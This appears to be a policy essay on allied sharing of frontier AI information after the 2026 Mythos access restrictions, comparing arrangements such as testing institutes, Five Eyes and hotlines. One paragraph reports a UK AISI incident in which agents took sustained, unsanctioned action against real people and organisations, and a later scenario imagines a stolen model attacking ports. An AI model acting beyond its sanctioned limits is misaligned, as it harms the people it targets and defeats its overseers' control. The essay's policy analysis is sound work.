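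On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. Each organisation first had to meet the company's security requirements. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed the same day that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, citing the *Financial Times*, also lists India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European countries besides Britain. NATO also joined, along with SWIFT and Euroclear, which handle international payments and securities trades. Outside Japan, the available accounts mostly name countries and companies,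 so it is unclear which other governments received the model themselves.

Ten days later, the US export order cut off every foreign user (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption. Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

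The partial reversal on June 26 again left allies out, because it restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The new letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A Japanese engineer at an approved American company could use the model, but Japan's finance ministry could not. Since officials were willing to exempt foreigners whose employers they trusted, they could presumably have added a few allied institutes to the list of approved organisations.

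After Commerce dropped the controls on June 30, Anthropic worked with the government to restore international partners' access to Mythos. ENISA began testing Mythos 5, for defensive use only, about three months after Anthropic's original offer. Europe was responsible for part of the delay because its officials had to settle the terms for secure access before ENISA could use the model (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). They could have settled those terms before anyone made an offer. The Commission now plans to have a secure testing platform by the end of 2026, which should shorten the next negotiation.

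Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on September 1 without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ENISA did not get the model either. UK AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that Britain would also be unable to test new OpenAI models. The White House had asked both companies to hold back new models until American officials had reviewed them.

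On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Narayan had lobbied Washington for this access, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives reach an agreement. Few allies have a monarch who could play this role, so an arrangement that depends on one would not scale. Asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

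The US government has a reasonable case for seeing an American model first, because its officials may find that the model is easy to steal or misuse, and every extra copy or account adds some risk. But this early access needs a time limit. An allied institute could start when the 30-day preview in the June executive order ends or, better, work alongside the Americans from the beginning.

### What an ally's tests can add

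UK AISI's published results on Mythos Preview helped people who never had access to the model. AISI found that once someone had given it access to a network, the model could attack at least small and weakly defended company systems without human help. AISI's practice networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would defeat a well-defended system. A hospital administrator in Portugal can use the finding to decide what to fix first, and publishing it gives attackers little useful information.

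The institute has also provided information about incidents. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. ITPro identifies the model as Mythos 5. British officials therefore learned something about an American model that American officials would want to know, and the institute published its findings.

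The same incident gives developers a reason to be careful about outside testers. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has published a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them. A locked-down test site, logs that the developer can inspect, and an agreed procedure for stopping a test would address most of a developer's reasonable objections, but they would not resolve an objection from the White House.

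### Seven arrangements compared

Five existing arrangements and two proposals could carry some of this information. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Speed | Detail | Secrecy | Members | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK testing institutes | Days to weeks | High, on models | Secret work possible for cleared staff | Two | Memorandum of understanding and voluntary company agreements |
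| International network of institutes | Months | Moderate, mostly on methods | Little protection for secrets | About ten governments | Voluntary |
| Five Eyes intelligence channels | Minutes to hours | High on attackers, lower on models | Very high | Five | Long-standing intelligence agreements |
| Direct deals between developers and governments | Hours in a crisis, months to set up | Up to full use of a model | Set by contract | Whoever the developer chooses and Washington permits | Contract |
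| EU legal duties | Days to weeks | Whatever the Commission can demand | Legal duty of confidentiality | EU | AI Act |
| Overlapping circles, proposed by Zelikow and colleagues | Fast at the centre | Falls as the circles widen | High at the centre | A small core, then suppliers, then most countries | New agreements |
| Allied partnership, proposed by Belfield | Immediate for partners | Complete | High | United States, allies and companies | New agreements, money and probably laws |

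The American and British institutes have the best record of joint work. According to AISI, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. Two teams can split the work, catch each other's mistakes and compare results from the same model. But the institutes' memorandum gives Britain no right to access a model, and it could not protect British access in 2026.

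The wider network grew out of a 2024 summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes fairly well what the network can do. Members can agree on how to test an agent or report a result, which makes a Japanese finding understandable in Canada. The network has no emergency role, and adding one would be difficult because its members differ so much in security clearances and staff.

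Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, can share secrets that the institutes' network can't. But its most visible publication on AI in 2026 contained no secrets. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), released on June 22, the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the statement does not specifically cite classified sources. That made it easy to publish but of little use to an engineer. When it appeared, the other four countries had no access to Mythos 5 because the United States had banned their citizens from using it.

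Direct agreements between developers and allied governments provide the most detail, because the developer owns the model, but they scale badly. Five developers and 15 governments would need 75 agreements, while a shared hub would need 20, one for each participant. A developer can also cancel an agreement, and a US export order overrides it.

The EU is the only ally with a strong legal claim to this information. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August, too late to help when the EU lost access in June. Even now they may not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners and could argue is not on the European market. A company facing both a Commission demand and an American export ban would probably comply with the ban and withdraw the model from Europe. The law is much more useful for getting facts about incidents involving widely used models, because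 the developer can't easily give up hundreds of millions of customers.

In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues proposed a set of overlapping groups. A small defence coalition, starting with the American and British institutes, would do the most dangerous work, such as finding out what an enemy could build. A wider suppliers' group would bring together countries that control parts of the supply chain for AI chips. A still wider community of institutes would discuss common safety problems and could include China. The coalition would stay separate from regulators, so that companies could show it their work without giving regulators evidence that might lead to fines.

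Zelikow and colleagues advise against using the Five Eyes as the core of a new coalition, because that alliance grew out of wartime code-breaking and its membership reflects that history. This is good advice for AI, since Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter more to the chip supply than New Zealand does. The Five Eyes do have decades of practice in vetting staff and protecting each other's secrets, which a new coalition would need years to copy. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that the coalition adopt those practices but choose its own members.

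The United States and Britain worked closely on the atomic bomb, fell out over sharing its secrets and later reconciled. Something similar happened much faster between June and October 2026. An inner circle that depends on the mood in Washington will keep having such breaks unless its members write down what each owes the others.

Belfield's proposal goes furthest: the United States, its allies and the companies would train frontier models together at well-guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, which would gradually absorb the separate projects. Those who joined would be rewarded with access to the most advanced chips. Because allies would help build the models, they would no longer have to ask what the models could do. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades, and concedes that the case for them weakens if developers stop needing enormous amounts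 of computing power. A more immediate difficulty is that the US government is unlikely to share ownership of a model with Britain if it is reluctant to let British scientists test it.

### A stolen model in three ports

On a Tuesday night in May 2027, a cyberattack stops the cranes at ports in Britain, Belgium and Japan. A developer in California recognises the attacker's behaviour as that of its unreleased model, which somebody has evidently stolen. The copy is running on rented servers in the Netherlands. The NSA has an intercepted message that points to a foreign intelligence service.

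The developer calls the Dutch server company within the first hour. It also warns the Japanese port, which is a customer and has a named contact, but it knows nobody at the Belgian port. If the Dutch company believes the caller, it can switch off the servers, but it may want to hear from its own government first.

The NSA sends the intercept to the other Five Eyes agencies just as quickly. Of the four countries directly involved, only Britain receives it. The Netherlands, which could end the attack, is outside the alliance, and so are Belgium and Japan. NSA analysts have to write a version without the intercept and get permission to send it. They could do this in minutes if the agencies had agreed beforehand to always send server addresses to every affected country.

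By morning, British ministers want to know whether the stolen model could also be used to attack power stations. UK AISI can tell them what the previous version could do, but not what the stolen one can do unless the US Commerce Department's testing centre has already shared its results or the developer gives UK AISI emergency access, which might require an export licence. Joint testing before release would help UK AISI answer the ministers' question.

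The EU's AI Office may receive a formal report later in the week, though the developer could argue that the AI Act does not cover an unreleased model. The report could reach the Belgian and Dutch authorities, but Britain and Japan have no right to it. Weeks later, the international network could design a common test for attacks on port equipment that members could use to check other models.

If the circles existed, the defence coalition would handle the intercept and the test results, and the suppliers' group would help stop the thief from buying more chips. On the first night, phoning people from a good contact list would be at least as fast as working through either group. Under Belfield's plan, any of the four countries that had joined would know the model well, but the stolen model would be the allies' joint one, and a single leak would have harmed all of them.

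Different kinds of information suit different channels, several of which could work now. National cyber agencies can exchange signs of attacks through existing contacts, with consent agreed in advance. The Five Eyes partners can share the intercept. The two institutes can share evaluation results, and the network can share test methods. The EU can use its laws to obtain facts about incidents involving released models. Direct deals are still the only practical way to get access to a model itself.

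Giving allies access to models during an emergency requires a small legal change. The Commerce Department could publish a standing exemption from export controls for named allied institutes. Extending the defence coalition beyond Britain mainly requires trust, since governments could sign a memorandum in a week but would take much longer to vet each other's staff. A joint development project would require legal change, trust and a great deal of money.

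### Small trusted groups or broad sharing

Officials in RAND's European exercises debated whether to share threat intelligence with a few trusted allies or with many countries. A small group is less likely to leak. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent for a group of five and about 45 per cent for a group of 30. Small groups also decide faster, and their members are more likely to know each other.

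A flaw in widely used software puts a clinic in Kenya at risk along with a bank in London. Attackers look for organisations that nobody has warned, and once inside one network they can use it to reach others. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that a "trusted partners" scheme, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies discussed in June, will increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. Excluded countries might turn to Chinese open-source models, which would leave American officials knowing even less about how those countries use AI.

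Supporters and opponents of wide sharing are often talking about different kinds of information. A leaked list of the server addresses an attacker uses does little harm, because the attacker already knows them and can change them within hours. A leaked test showing how to get a model to design a virus could be dangerous for years. Governments should therefore decide how widely to share information based on how long a leak would do damage and who would find the information useful. Server addresses and software fixes should go to everyone who could be attacked, while detailed tests of a model's ability to help build weapons should stay with a handful of people.

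Some warnings can be public from the start. NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) lists an advisory that three American agencies published on September 8, 2026, about Chinese companies' industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models by collecting the models' answers. Publishing it made sense even though Chinese companies could read it too, because any developer might be a target and the agencies could not brief them all in private.

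### Allies without frontier developers

A country without a frontier developer can't inspect a model on its own authority unless its market is large enough for it to enforce a law like the EU's. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June directive may be only the start of governments treating AI development as a security matter. If so, such countries should expect more interruptions.

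Allies have things to offer in return. Britain has testers whose findings American officials can use. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories need. Any country that hosts data centres may be the only one able to switch off a runaway agent, and its hospitals and banks hold the logs when an agent attacks them. An offer of fast help with server shutdowns in exchange for early warnings would be far more credible than a threat to withhold chip equipment over a delayed model test, because both sides would need the exchange to work and the threat would be grossly disproportionate.

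The Next Web argues that Britain's failure in June is a reason to build alternatives at home. A country that built its own model would gain engineers who understand frontier AI. But the model would not show what a more advanced American one could do, and most countries could not afford to build one. Chatham House instead recommends more cooperation among middle powers, which could share a test site, pool their experts and negotiate with developers as a group. The EU's planned platform could become that site if the Commission let non-members such as Britain and Canada use it.

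Smaller and poorer countries have the least bargaining power because a developer gains little from a separate deal with each of them. Public test results and free software fixes matter much more to them than model access, which they would lack the staff to use.

### Scenarios that allies can exchange without secrets

Allies can prepare for crises together even while they disagree about access. Mengesha and colleagues built a library of 28 hypothetical crisis scenarios, all drawn from published sources. The library describes threats in general terms and contains no intelligence material, so one government can share it with another without asking permission.

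Each government could work through the same scenario and note who would detect the problem, who would take charge and which law would apply. Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing the answers across countries, since each country has the same tasks but different means of doing them. In the ports case, Belgium would find that it needed a Dutch official with the power to shut down servers, and the Dutch might find that no such official existed. The two governments could fix this in a few meetings.

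This preparation would also create contacts before a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House research on the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, which found that countries built their response networks during each crisis. A shared library of scenarios can't supply a warning or prove that a model is safe. Governments' answers to the scenarios would also be sensitive, because a list of what a country can't do would interest an attacker. Allies could share the scenarios freely and keep their worst gaps private.

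### A line between Washington and Beijing

The planned US–China line for AI incidents would connect governments that do not trust each other with secrets. It would carry short messages such as "these agents are not ours" or "please switch off these servers". Originator control hardly matters there, because each side sends only what it is willing to let a rival know. Test results, model access and forecasts would not be shared over the line.

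Even limited information sharing could be valuable. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise first suspected China of the attack, then needed its help against AI agents that nobody controlled. An early message from Beijing could have included logs for American analysts to check, though it would not have proved China's innocence.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teleprinter link because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a translated phone call, and operators tested it every hour. A hotline requires much less trust than a treaty. The two governments agreed on theirs several weeks before they signed their first nuclear arms control treaty, which Zelikow and colleagues say took 18 years to reach.

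A hotline for AI crises works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. An AI hotline should therefore connect technical duty officers who practise regularly and are allowed to exchange basic facts without waiting for a minister. Either side could still lie, or use a false alarm to learn how quickly the other detects an attack.

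Allies also have an interest in the crisis line between the United States and China. If the United States used it to ask China to shut down servers that were attacking a Japanese port, Japan would want to know what each side had said. The United States should agree with its allies in advance which messages it will pass on. Otherwise, an ally could learn of an attack on its own ports later than China does.
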